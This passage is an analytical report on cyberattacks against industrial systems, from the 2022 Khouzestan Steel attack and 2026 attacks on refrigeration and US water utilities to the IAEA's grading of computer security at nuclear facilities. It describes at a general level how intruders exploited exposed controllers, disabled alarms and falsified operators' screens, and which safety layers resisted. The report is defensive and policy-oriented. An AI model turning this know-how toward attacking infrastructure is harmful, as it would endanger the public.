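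Khouzestan Steel said it could not continue production "due to technical problems" after cyberattacks (RFE/RL, *Iranian Steel Firm Halts Production After Cyberattack*, 2022), but its chief executive denied any damage that would affect customers (Debre, *Cyberattack Forces Iran Steel Company to Halt Production*, 2022). A local news channel said the attack had failed because a power cut had already idled the factory, according to SecurityWeek. The video makes this doubtful, since an idle plant would be unlikely to have molten steel to spill. If the footage is genuine and dates from that day, the group damaged at least one machine.

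ThreatDown's *Predatory Sparrow massively disrupts steel factories while keeping workers safe* argues that Predatory Sparrow deliberately waited until the workers had left. That timing may be the best clue to what the group knew, because it would have needed a view of the factory floor and some idea of what the machine would do. The public evidence does not show how the group made the machine fail, or how much of the result it intended. CCDCOE lists several governments as possible sponsors, but no state has claimed the operation. The molten steel could have killed anyone standing near it, but no account describes a toxic release.

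### Refrigeration systems in 2026

In May 2026 cold rooms at an Israeli food producer began to warm up. The refrigeration engineers the company called in found that somebody had reprogrammed the controllers and locked them out, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. They had expected a mechanical fault. The plant had two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. The engineers restored the older one the same night, but on the newer one the attacker had erased the controller's configuration and then destroyed three compressors.

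The compressors, which were built to compress gas, failed because liquid carbon dioxide got into them. The system's relief valves opened and vented carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. The engineers traced every wire in the electrical panel to rebuild the configuration. They also had to rework much of the system because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. This work took most of a week, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026).

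The attacker had entered the company's office network with remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update. The attack ran no malware on the controllers and required only ordinary control functions and a knowledge of refrigeration. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a front directed by the Iranian state. All the published accounts depend on Profero, and the food company remains unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the engineering details.

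Carbon dioxide can suffocate people in an enclosed space, but none of the accounts mentions injuries. The episode also shows a limit of mechanical safeguards. A relief valve protects a vessel by releasing its contents, and whether that is harmless depends on what the vessel holds and where the valve discharges.

Five months later, on the night of 11 October, attackers warmed refrigerators and freezers in supermarkets across France. AFP's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attack affected at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and more than 100 Coopérative U shops. The Paris prosecutor's office later put the number of victims at around 700, according to Martin's *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (2026). A second wave on 2 November reached shops in at least nine countries,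 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*. Nobody has claimed either attack, and the authorities had not publicly identified a culprit by early November.

The attackers destroyed a great deal of food but perhaps little machinery. Intermarché's chief executive expected losses of tens of millions of euros nationwide in a single day, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. In one shop near Bordeaux, the heat set off the sprinklers, which flooded the stock room. According to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*, prosecutors are investigating reports of fires, but Intermarché's parent company knew of no fires at its own shops, only smoke from overheated equipment. None of these accounts describes a release of refrigerant.

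Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, thought "a 15-year-old kid could have done this", according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. Many of the controllers were reachable from the internet, and the manufacturer Danfoss told AFP that most of its affected products were too old to receive security updates. But the attackers had probed systems weeks beforehand, Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports. Investigators have not publicly established exactly how the attackers got in, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets*, so Tellier's judgement is provisional.

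### Whether process knowledge is the main barrier

Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, reviews published attacks every quarter. In its review of the second quarter of 2026, it found that attempts to interfere with industrial equipment were becoming more frequent, but that many were "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Malware aimed at Israeli water plants, for example, was so unfinished that it deleted itself. The team admires fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that researchers identified only in 2026. Fast16 introduced small errors into engineering simulations, including simulations of nuclear explosions, and its makers evidently understood the physics. The team also credits the attacker at the Israeli food plant with considerable understanding of refrigeration, and expects AI tools eventually to make up for most attackers' lack of such knowledge.

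The Help Net Security article *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that attacks causing physical damage are rare because few of the people who want to carry them out have spent years in the industry. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but working out which command will destroy the machine takes engineering knowledge, which the article calls the "scarce ingredient".

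Natanz is the clearest support for the argument. The pressure attack required detailed knowledge of one secret plant, and acquiring that knowledge took the resources of a state. The food plant attack supports the argument less strongly. Profero believes that a state directed the attacker, but thousands of technicians have the trade knowledge involved, and a group could get it by recruiting one of them. So although process knowledge is scarce among hackers, many other people have it for common types of equipment.

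State backing does not guarantee success either. In spring 2025, a group that Swedish officials link to Russia tried to disrupt a thermal power plant in Sweden, but the plant's built-in protection stopped the attack, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026).

The French attack counts against the argument. The attackers needed to know little more than that food spoils when it gets warm, and the controllers already let them warm it. The damage came from the number of shops they could reach. Calcalist quotes an executive at the security firm Claroty who cites an earlier attack in Israel, in which intruders defrosted a supermarket's produce, as an example of attackers choosing easy targets. Kaspersky ICS CERT writes in its overview of incidents that the organisations that suffered most had neglected the security of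 their control systems, mainly to save money.

Crude interference can also set off a safety function. In April 2026 a student in Taiwan used radio equipment to trigger emergency braking on four high-speed trains, stopping them for 48 minutes. Like a forced trip at a chemical plant, the braking was disruptive but led to a safe state.

The argument is also somewhat circular, because analysts infer an attacker's knowledge from the damage and then explain the damage by that knowledge. At the food plant, the same intruder destroyed compressors on one system but did no lasting damage to the other, which knowledge alone does not explain. The German case could have been an expert operation or a blunder.

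Process knowledge probably matters more for causing a toxic or radioactive release, where several protection layers have to fail, than for spoiling food or breaking a compressor, where one weakness can be enough. At the food plant, the relief valves opened even though the attacker controlled the electronics. But these cases don't show how difficult it would be to cause a release, because no account shows the attackers trying to poison anyone, and at Natanz, and perhaps at Khouzestan, they seem to have taken care to limit the harm.

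## Intrusions at water systems

In early 2000 a man in Queensland, Australia, deliberately released raw sewage through the control system of the local council, Maroochy Shire. Later intruders at water systems have mostly known less and done less harm. They got in because utilities had left controllers reachable from the internet, sometimes with the manufacturer's default password.

### Maroochy Shire, 2000

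Vitek Boden had worked on the council's sewage control system as a contractor, and the council had refused him a full-time job. Between February and April 2000 he used a stolen radio, a controller and a copy of the control software to interfere with pumping stations. MITRE ATT&CK's *Maroochy Water Breach* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, puts the resulting spill at 800,000 litres, while Tofino Security's *Case Profile* puts it at up to one million. The sewage fouled more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and ran into a tidal canal. It killed marine life and turned a creek black, and the clean-up took days. Boden received a two-year prison sentence in November 2001.

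Council staff first looked for ordinary faults. Pumps ran continually or switched off, alarms sounded too often and settings changed. Then, at about eleven one night, an engineer adjusting the pumping stations noticed somebody changing his settings back, according to a staff member quoted in Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*. At one stage Boden turned off every alarm. There was a similar delay in recognising the attack at Petro Rabigh after the first shutdown.

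Boden's conviction makes this the most firmly attributed case at a water system. He had the right equipment and knew the network from the inside, so it is a poor example of an unskilled attack. But he had few protection layers to defeat, because when a sewage pump stops, the station fills and eventually overflows unless somebody responds to the alarm.

### Oldsmar, 2021

On 5 February 2021, the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, learned of an intrusion at the water treatment plant in the city of Oldsmar (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant*, 2021). Three days later, Sheriff Bob Gualtieri told reporters that somebody had used remote-access software to raise the dosing setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that water plants add in small amounts to reduce acidity. An operator saw the change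 and reversed it immediately. Gualtieri said the public was never in danger (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2021).

Two years later, officials cast doubt on whether there had been an outside attack. CyberScoop reported that Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, called the episode a "non-event" that an overzealous employee had set off, and said the FBI had found no evidence of outside access. The FBI said more cautiously that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. According to Bay News 9 (2023), the bureau did not say when it had finished its investigation or why it had not published the result. Another agency's spokesman said its investigation was still open.

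The FBI said it could not confirm an intrusion at Oldsmar, and someone may simply have made a mistake at a keyboard. The statement does not rule out an intrusion, but it leaves little reason to treat the incident as an outsider's attempt to poison a town, which is how many people still cite it.

### Why a changed dosing setting rarely reaches a customer

The Oldsmar plant had other protection, regardless of who changed the setting. Braithwaite said in 2021 that if the operator had missed the change, the water's acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time to correct it.

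Most treatment plants have several layers of protection against a chemical overdose. A dosing pump can deliver only what its size allows, whatever number someone enters on a screen. Engineers can limit the dose further by feeding the pump from a small tank instead of the main chemical store. A much larger flow of water then dilutes the chemical. Treated water usually sits in a storage tank with water treated earlier, and the delay gives staff a chance to notice a problem. Instruments further along measure the water's acidity and chlorine, and staff test samples by hand. If a reading looks wrong, an operator can stop the pump at its own switch, isolate the tank and warn customers.

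Pump size, dilution and storage offer protection that doesn't depend on a computer. An alarm may share a controller with the dosing pump, so an instrument with its own alarm, or a person with a test kit, protects better against an intruder.

Small systems are more likely to lack some of these layers of protection. They typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and depend heavily on contractors, according to Philip Stupak, a former US assistant national cyber director quoted in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). A small plant may also run unattended for much of the day and have less storage and fewer continuous monitoring instruments than a city plant. Simpler equipment partly offsets these weaknesses, because many small plants use few chemicals and small pumps, and their staff can run the equipment by hand. No plant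 of any size is completely protected, and equipment faults alone have occasionally sent customers water containing too much of a treatment chemical.

At least one group has tried to build a tool for this kind of attack. The security firm Darktrace analysed ZionSiphon, malware meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure at Israeli treatment and desalination plants. The sample first appeared on 29 June 2025, five days after that month's war between Iran and Israel ended, according to The Hacker News (2026). It could spread on USB sticks, which would have helped it reach computers without an internet connection. SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* reports that the malware's code contains a hidden message about "poisoning the population".

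Kaspersky ICS CERT described the ZionSiphon malware as so unfinished that it deleted itself. It checked whether it had reached an Israeli target, but a programming error made the check fail even when it had. *Inside ZionSiphon* (Paganini, 2026) describes the malware as ineffective "for now", and its makers could presumably correct the error. A working version would still have to deal with the pumps, storage and testing at a particular plant, and a chlorine setting in a file is not evidence that its makers understood any of these. Messages in the program suggest anti-Israel hackers, but anyone could have written them. The published accounts do not name an author or describe ZionSiphon changing the water at a real plant.

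### Exposed controllers from 2023 to 2025

On 25 November 2023, intruders took over a controller at a pumping station of the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania. The station regulated water pressure for two nearby townships. The controller came from Unitronics, an Israeli company, and its screen displayed an anti-Israel message. An alarm alerted the staff, who switched to manual operation, and customers did not lose water.

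Aliquippa was one victim of a wider campaign by a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers. The group looked for Unitronics controllers exposed to the internet, many of which had a default password or none. It compromised at least 75 devices in the United States and replaced the programs on them, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies. The US government attributes the group to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and sanctioned six of the command's officials in February 2024. As with Triton, outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, but the group publicly claimed attacks of this kind and the government has stated the attribution without reservation.

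In January 2024 a water tank in Muleshoe, a small Texas town, overflowed for more than half an hour after someone accessed its controls remotely. The city disconnected the system and ran it by hand. A group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of the controls being manipulated, and that July the US Treasury sanctioned two of its members, citing the overflow. The group's part in the attack is therefore fairly well established. Mandiant, the security firm that also investigated Triton, linked the group to Russian military intelligence, but it is less clear whether anyone in the Russian state ordered the attack.

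On 7 April 2025, intruders fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and water ran out for about four hours before anyone noticed. The extra flow was a small fraction of what the river could carry, and nobody was hurt. The owner suspected that they got in through a weak password on a control panel connected to the internet. In August the head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such operations were meant to create fear as much as damage. The Russian embassy in Oslo rejected the accusation. Norway has published little of its evidence, although a video of the controls appeared online, as at Muleshoe.

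The intruders at Muleshoe and Bremanger needed hardly any process knowledge, because a tank overflows if its pump keeps running and an open valve lets water out. Both intrusions caused a physical release, but only of a little extra water in places where it did no harm.

### The 2026 attacks in the United States

US agencies issued a more serious warning on 7 April 2026. They wrote that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting internet-connected controllers in several sectors since at least March, probably in response to hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. The US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that the victims included drinking water and wastewater systems (EPA, 2026). Some organisations lost money or had to interrupt operations. The Iranian link is the agencies' assessment, and they did not publish the intelligence behind it.

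The FBI, CISA and other agencies expanded the warning on 22 July. At one site, the FBI found that the intruders had loaded a program that let the controller keep doing its ordinary work but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies did not identify the site and reported no injuries there. Elsewhere in the update, they described changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so that equipment could become unsafe without warning the operators. The intruders also falsified the data on operators' screens. As in Triton, a safety function was lost, but through ordinary controllers rather than a separate safety system.

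Four days after the update, on 26 and 27 July, intruders struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes the effects in the four cities that first came forward:

| City | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Braham | The water plant went offline and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible |
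| Plymouth | Communications failed at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, which staff ran by hand |
| South St. Paul | Automated controls were affected, but services continued |
| Maple Plain | Automated controls were affected and the city declared a local emergency, but services continued |

Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, had the worst outage of the four. MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) reports that the city announced at about 9:30 on the Monday morning that its plant was offline "for an unknown reason", and blamed a cyberattack a few hours later. The attackers had shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant, so for a time residents had only the water already in the tower. Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a request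 that residents save water lasted a few hours and that the attack did not affect water quality.

Minnesota officials called a system "impacted" if investigators had found malicious activity in its technology, so the figure of 30 may include many communities whose water was not interrupted, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. Michigan reported nine affected systems, all of which continued to operate safely. National counts differ for similar reasons. At the end of July the FBI knew of incidents in at least seven states. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted that month, though not all of them were necessarily disrupted, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

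The intruders reached controllers over the internet, then changed passwords and network addresses so that operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Many of the controllers were connected through cellular modems. CISA (2026) warned that operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed such modems without recording them, so even a well-run utility might not know it was exposed. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) points out that contractors had also set up several customers' networks in much the same way, which may have let the attackers repeat one success at other sites.

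Some utilities had problems beyond a lockout. The FBI received reports of flooding and lost water pressure, and CISA reported that some systems had told customers to boil their water. When pressure falls, dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes through leaks, so an intruder can make drinking water unsafe without tampering with a dosing pump or knowing any chemistry. The danger is mainly infection, which boiling the water is effective at preventing, and none of these accounts mentions anyone falling ill.

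No government agency had publicly named the July attackers by the end of that month. *The New York Times* reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to Iran, though their assessment was preliminary. The officials said someone might have posed as Iranian to raise tensions, but experts told the newspaper this was unlikely. President Donald Trump blamed the state of Minnesota, which he called "grossly incompetent", without offering evidence. In August, CyberAv3ngers and another Iran-linked group, APT IRAN, claimed the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026).

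Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that the security firm Tenable also suspected CyberAv3ngers, because the group had a history of attacking small utilities and the attacks came so soon after the federal update. Both arguments are circumstantial. Anyone could have read the update, and a group that wants publicity has reason to claim attacks it did not carry out. The intruders described in the update also rewrote programs on the controllers, whereas those in July mostly locked people out, although at least one organisation found altered programs. Iran is the most plausible suspect, but the public evidence is weaker than it is for Aliquippa. Minnesota's investigators could not at first determine whether one group was responsible for all the incidents in the state.

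### Nuisance or rehearsal

The physical effects so far support those who regard these attacks as a nuisance. Since Maroochy, intruders at water systems have defaced screens, overflowed a tank, opened a valve and left a small city dependent on its water tower for a few hours. Staff have usually recovered by switching to manual control. CyberAv3ngers and Cyber Army of Russia Reborn both publicised their attacks, and a message on a screen or a video of a utility's controls can frighten people far from the site. On this view, the attackers want attention, and the best response is to disconnect the controllers and stay calm.

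*The Register*, a technology news site, reported that the July attacks were a test for a larger campaign, but TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) treats this claim as speculation. Joe Slowik, a threat researcher at the data company Dataminr, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that disruptions had been occurring in several sectors since the spring and that this was "a big deal", but he did not call the attacks a test. In Farmington Voice's *Lawmakers Push New Funding After Cyberattacks on Water Utilities*, James Turgal, a former FBI agent now at the security firm Optiv, warned that similar attacks could spread to health care, transport and energy, with worse consequences.

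The July lockouts would be an odd way to rehearse a later attack because, unlike the group behind Triton, the attackers revealed their presence to every operator they locked out and gave utilities across the country a reason to unplug their modems. They may still have learned something useful, such as how many systems they could disrupt in two days and how quickly staff recovered.

The program changes reported in the July update are better evidence of preparation. An intruder who only wants attention doesn't need to quietly disable an alarm or falsify an operator's screen. Someone who does both is removing the ways people would notice a dangerous condition. The agencies nevertheless described the group's purpose as disruption, and they published no evidence that it had chosen a process whose failure would release something toxic. Most of these attacks can fairly be called a nuisance, but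 some of the intruders were learning to do worse. An intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, and an August 2026 US advisory on AI-written attack scripts suggest that AI models could make up for missing skills, which may soon let more intruders do the same.

In November 2026 somebody tried to break into the Algonquin Dam's systems in Illinois. Employees blocked the attempt and the dam kept operating safely, according to Hindustan Times' *Illinois investigates apparent cyberattack on Algonquin Dam on Fox River*. State officials had no indication of a link to other attacks and did not say whether the intruder had targeted the dam's controls or office computers.

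### Rules for US water utilities

US water utilities face few binding rules on computer security. The federal programme for securing hazardous chemicals exempted them. Since 2018 federal law has required systems that serve more than 3,300 people, about twice the population of Braham, to assess their risks, including those to their electronic systems, and to certify to the EPA that they have done so.

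In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further with a memorandum telling states to include the security of operational technology in sanitary surveys, their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two trade bodies, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, joined them. They argued that the EPA had imposed a new obligation without following the proper rule-making procedure, that sanitary inspectors were the wrong people to judge computer security, and that small utilities could not afford the work. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026) summarises press coverage that presents the withdrawal as part of the background to the 2026 attacks.

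It is unclear whether the memorandum would have prevented much. States inspect most community water systems every three years, so by July 2026 an inspector would probably have asked most of the victims about remote access to their controllers. Some utilities would have removed that access. But inspectors might have missed modems that the utility had no record of, and inspections do not provide money for repairs.

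Since July 2026 the federal government has mostly offered advice and voluntary help. CISA told utilities to take controllers off the internet, and published guidance with partner agencies in Australia, Britain and Canada on isolating vital equipment so that services can continue during an attack. The FBI and the EPA recommended practising manual operation and keeping a controller's key switch in the "run" position, which staff at Petro Rabigh had neglected to do. On 31 August the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas in which companies including Microsoft, Google and Dragos help utilities find and fix weaknesses for free, as Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas* (2026) reports.

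New obligations would need an act of Congress or a final regulation. A bill proposed by Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar would provide an extra $300 million a year for cybersecurity through existing water funds, require large utilities to cover cybersecurity in their risk planning, and extend federal incident reporting to publicly owned systems that had been exempt. CISA was also working on general reporting rules for critical infrastructure under a separate law. During the summer, lawyers expected it to finish them in September 2026.

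People in the industry agree more about funding than about mandatory rules. AWWA (2026), the water works association that had opposed the EPA in court, asked Congress in August for the support that utilities "have long needed". Turgal wants mandatory minimum standards and either an independent regulator or a stronger EPA. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, proposes stronger defences for large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. Treating large and small utilities differently makes sense, because a utility with two technical employees may be unable to meet a rule that a large city can. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the University of Minnesota's Water Resources Center, notes in the center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* that even a municipal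 system has wells, pumps, tanks and towers, each with its own sensors and computers.

Volunteers and trade groups are already trying to provide the hands-on help. In August the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a project that grew out of a hackers' conference, opened the Water Watch Center for utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. By late November, more than 100 systems in 26 states had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). Stupak puts the number of water districts in the country at about 100,000, so roughly one in a thousand had contacted the centre.

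## Computer security at nuclear facilities

Nuclear operators work under much stricter computer security rules than water utilities, and an intruder usually has to get past more barriers at a nuclear site to harm the public. No publicly known cyberattack has caused a radioactive release. In the best-known incidents, malware or intruders reached office computers, stored documents and monitoring displays, but not the systems that shut a reactor down.

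### What a release from a reactor requires

Nearly all the radioactive material in a reactor is inside its fuel. For a large release, the fuel has to overheat or break apart, and then the barriers around it have to fail. *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists three fundamental safety functions that prevent this: control of reactivity, removal of heat from the reactor and the fuel store, and confinement of radioactive material.

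Reactivity describes whether the nuclear chain reaction is growing or dying away. If operators lose control of it, the reactor's power can surge. At Chernobyl in 1986, a surge destroyed the reactor within seconds. In most power reactors today, the chain reaction weakens by itself as the fuel and water heat up. Chernobyl's design lacked this physical safeguard under the conditions of the accident.

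A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because material left by earlier fission continues to decay. Just after shutdown, this decay produces about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power, or around 200 megawatts for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. A day later it still produces roughly 15 megawatts, enough to boil away the cooling water and eventually melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat off. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

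Several barriers can contain radioactive material even if the fuel melts. The fuel is a ceramic sealed inside metal tubes. In most power reactors, a thick steel vessel and its pipework surround the fuel, and a concrete or steel containment building surrounds the vessel. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the vessel and the containment held and little radioactive material escaped, whereas the containments at Fukushima leaked.

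None of these accidents involved an intruder, but they show what an intruder would have to do to cause a release. The intruder would have to disable cooling or reactivity control, defeat the backup systems and stop staff from restoring the lost function. The containment would also have to fail. Forcing a shutdown would not be enough, just as at a chemical plant. When cooling is lost, staff usually have hours before the fuel is damaged. After Fukushima, many countries required plants to keep portable pumps and generators for use in that time.

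### Digital, analogue and passive protection

Nuclear plants differ in how much their safety systems rely on software. Many older reactors use analogue circuits and relays, while newer or refurbished ones often use digital controllers. Both kinds also have protections that contain no software.

| Safety function | Equipment that may be digital | Protection that needs no software |
|---|---|---|
| Control of reactivity | The protection system that orders a trip, and the controls that adjust power | A hard-wired manual trip, and control rods that drop by gravity when their magnets lose power |
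| Removal of heat | Controls for pumps and valves, and operators' displays | Water that circulates because hot water rises, and pumps that staff can start by hand |
| Confinement | Signals that close isolation valves, and radiation monitors | The fuel's metal tubes, the reactor vessel and the containment structure |

Engineers install several copies of a safety channel so that one can fail without disabling the trip. But copies that run the same program share its errors, so a single error can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an attack can have the same effect. The IAEA warns in 33-T, its 2018 guide to nuclear instrumentation and control systems, that a malicious act could bypass several levels of safety protection or make them fail at once.

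The usual safeguard is a diverse backup, which does the same job with different technology. Sizewell B, a British reactor that opened in 1995, has a computer-based protection system and a second system that uses magnetic logic instead of software. In November 2009, the regulators of Britain, France and Finland jointly objected that the original design of the EPR, a large French reactor, had too many complex connections between its control and safety systems. The British version gained a backup safety system without computers.

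The IAEA points out in 33-T that diverse technologies share fewer weaknesses, but that each brings weaknesses of its own and every extra subsystem is another target. A simple analogue backup avoids much of this problem because it has no program for an intruder to change. It still needs maintenance, and it can share a power supply or a sensor with the system it backs up.

### Fuel stores, reprocessing plants and radioactive sources

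Sites without an operating reactor face different dangers. Spent fuel first sits for several years in a deep pool of water, which cools it and shields staff from radiation. If the pumps stop, the large volume of water normally gives staff days to restore cooling or add water by other means. However, pools often lack the heavy containment of a reactor. Operators can later move the fuel to dry casks, sealed containers that are cooled by air flowing around them and have no pumps or controllers for an intruder to switch off.

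A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium, which makes it somewhat like a chemical works. It has no reactor to shut down, but its liquid waste needs cooling and ventilation for years. In 1957 the cooling system of a waste tank at the Soviet Mayak complex failed, and the tank exploded and contaminated a large area. Staff generally have longer to respond to a cooling failure than to a reactor accident, but they need accurate instruments to detect it.

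Hospitals, factories and research centres use radioactive sources, often as small sealed capsules. No process inside a capsule can drive its contents into the air. Computers matter at these sites mainly because they run door locks, alarms and inventories, and an intruder who disabled these systems could help somebody steal a source. The thief would then need to transport and spread the material, which goes beyond facility sabotage.

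### How the IAEA grades computer systems

Three IAEA documents cover computer security at nuclear sites. The most general, *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (42-G, 2021), is for governments, regulators and operators. The IAEA described it as its first implementing guide to cover computer security comprehensively. The 2018 document (33-T) covers control systems, and the 2021 *Techniques* document (17-T) explains how to organise protection across a whole facility.

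The IAEA's security guidance is not binding. States may adopt it in their own regulations, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, writes that the vast majority of member states have done so. Operators are legally required to follow it only where national law or a licence obliges them to.

The central idea is a graded approach, in which a system gets stronger protection the more harm it could cause if compromised. An operator first lists every function the facility must perform, such as tripping the reactor, controlling access to a room or issuing work permits, without yet considering which machines perform them. The operator then assigns each function a computer security level based on how serious the consequences would be if it went wrong, relative to the other functions. Each computer takes the level of the function it performs.

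The IAEA gives an example with five levels for a power plant.

| Level | What a compromised system could do | Example | Example rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cause radiological consequences for people off site | Reactor protection system | Data can leave over a network but not enter; no remote maintenance |
| 2 | Weaken safety in normal operation, the main nuclear process, emergency management or physical security | System that controls reactor power | Data flows outward, with only necessary acknowledgements or control signals returning; no remote maintenance |
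| 3 | Have another major effect, such as interrupting power generation | System that shows plant information to operators | No internet access; remote maintenance only case by case |
| 4 | Affect the plant's performance only in the longer term | Work permits and maintenance documents | No internet access; controlled remote maintenance |
| 5 | Have no effect on safety or on the plant's performance | Office email | Few restrictions on connections |

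A function's security level can differ from its existing safety classification. The IAEA gives the example of a radiation detector that protects workers but would also detect someone carrying nuclear material out. Its failure might be a modest safety problem but a serious security problem, so the operator should grade it by the more serious of the two. A seemingly minor function may also need a higher level if an important function depends on its data, water or power.

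The operator also has to consider how a system might misbehave. The IAEA ranks a hidden change, after which nobody knows what the system will do, as the worst case, followed by unexpected behaviour that operators can see, and then by open failure. Triton and Stuxnet both fit this ranking, since their makers wanted the equipment to appear normal. According to the IAEA, an ordinary safety analysis will not find every such case because it does not cover all the ways a malicious person could make equipment behave.

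Operators then group computers into zones. Each zone has one level, a defined boundary and controls on what can cross it. A zone at the top level may contain a single simple system in a locked area near the reactor, while a zone at the lowest level may extend to corporate offices. An outside intruder would have to cross several boundaries to reach the reactor protection system, giving staff a chance to detect the intrusion in the outer zones.

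Systems with different security levels are hard to separate in the control room, where operators need to watch the reactor protection system, adjust the reactor's power and read email. The IAEA suggests keeping the protection system in its own protected area and sending its readings to the control room through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. The display can then have a lower security level than the protection system, provided the protection system needs nothing from outside to do its job. A diode cannot protect the power controls, because operators have to send them commands, so the IAEA suggests putting them on an isolated network with physically protected cables. Email stays on a separate network, and locked panels and blocked ports stop people from connecting it to the control network.

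### Consequence, likelihood and the design basis threat

This approach avoids part of the problem that attacks pose for layer-of-protection analysis, which is that nobody can estimate how often a capable intruder will succeed. In 17-T, the IAEA notes that there is no internationally accepted method for quantifying security risk. It tells operators to set the likelihood of an attack at 1, meaning certainty, for scenarios that could lead to unacceptable radiological consequences or the theft of nuclear material. In 42-G, it likewise advises them to assess the severity of consequences regardless of their likelihood.

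The guidance is not entirely consistent on this point. In 33-T, three years earlier, the IAEA asked operators to determine the likelihood of each potential consequence from the available attack routes, the protective measures and the attackers' abilities. Estimating likelihood may still help operators decide how to spend a limited budget on preventing less serious harm. For the worst cases the later rule is better, because an operator who guessed that an attack was unlikely could justify weak protection for the systems that most need it.

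Each state decides which consequences of sabotage are unacceptable. It can set the threshold as a quantity of radioactive material released, a dose to a person at a given place, or a condition of the plant, such as serious core damage. The IAEA divides sabotage above the threshold into three categories: acts that would require urgent protection for people on site, acts that would require it for people off site, and acts that could cause severe radiation injuries off site.

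Many states set a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a nuclear site's security must be able to withstand, including their skills and tactics. The IAEA advises states to include cyberattacks, help from insiders and "blended" attacks that combine a cyber intrusion with a physical assault. The operator uses this description to list credible attacks on its own site and tests its defences against them. An insider may only pass on information, take an active part in the attack, or help unknowingly by opening a malicious email.

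The state is responsible for protecting against threats above the design basis threat because, in the IAEA's view, operators cannot be expected to protect against every level of threat. This division is easier to apply to an armed assault than to a cyberattack, because guards can delay armed attackers until police or soldiers arrive. A cyber intruder may act from another country and remain unnoticed for months, as at Petro Rabigh, so there may be no obvious moment to call for help. The IAEA asks states to arrange in advance who will respond to such attacks and with what resources.

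A design basis threat can also go out of date. The IAEA tells states to review the part on computer threats regularly because technology and attackers' methods change quickly. It published all three guides before AI models could carry out substantial parts of an intrusion. A state that wants operators to prepare for AI-assisted attackers therefore has to include them in its own threat assessment, which should then lead operators to review their defences.

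### Isolation and the conflict between safety and security

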